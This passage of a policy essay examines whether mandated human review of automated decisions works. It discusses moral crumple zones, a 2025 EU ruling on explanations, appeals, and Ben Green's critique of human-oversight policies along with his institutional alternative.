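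Responsibility is probably the weakest of these reasons to review each output. The law can hold a bank liable for an automated refusal just as it can for an employee's. Adding a reviewer may even blur responsibility. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system without having meaningful control over it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

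Explaining an automated decision doesn't always require a human reviewer either. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. The company that runs the software can supply this explanation, and a reviewer who merely repeats a generated justification adds nothing to it.

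The right to contest a decision is the best reason to involve a human reviewer, because the person appealing may have facts that the software lacked. For example, Athenia Rodney could tell Meta that hackers had seized her account. The reviewer must then decide whether to believe an explanation that no rule anticipated, and be able to act on it. Software could also review such appeals, but it may repeat the first system's mistake.

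Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against relying on such mandates in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also concluded that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial systems, because an agency can answer worries about a faulty algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision, adopt the algorithm, and then blame that person when it fails.

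His argument predates the wide use of generative AI and concerns governments, but the evidence on drafted replies and permission prompts supports its first step. Naito adds that the law presumes reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve. He cites research on patent examiners in which promotions that reduced the time for each application led examiners to search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. An examiner still decided each application, so the process would have satisfied a rule that only required a person to decide.

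An inspector who counts only corrections can also miss that reviewers are overloaded. Suppose the clinic's 10,000 monthly drafts contain 100 serious errors, and clinicians correct 35 of them. If the drafts and errors both double and the clinicians' catch rate falls by half, to 17.5%, they still correct 35 errors a month, but the number they release rises from 65 to 165.

Defenders can reply that poor review is a reason to enforce better conditions rather than abandon the requirement. The European and British tests already exclude a purely nominal reviewer, at least on paper. Much of the evidence that review fails comes from people looking for rare errors in a long queue. Hearing an appeal is a different task, because the applicant has identified the disputed decision and can say what is wrong with it. The queue evidence doesn't establish that people handle appeals badly.

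Green's critique remains relevant despite this reply, because many people never appeal. A patient who doesn't know that software ranked her referral has no reason to contest it, and someone in a crisis may lack the time or confidence to appeal. An appeal also can't settle whether an agency should have used the system at all. If an algorithm relies on biased arrest records, reversing a few of its decisions doesn't correct the bias in the rest.

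Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on the employee who has to catch the algorithm's errors. However, the process would take time, and public approval suits a welfare system much better than a private clinic's message tool.

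The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Prior approval could stop an agency from introducing a system that nobody can oversee, but an applicant whose payslip was misread by an approved system would still need the right to contest. The clinic could adopt the evidence requirement without a public vote by testing, before launch, how many known errors its clinicians catch in drafts. If they caught only a third, the clinic couldn't honestly present their review as its main protection for patients, even if the law accepted their signatures.
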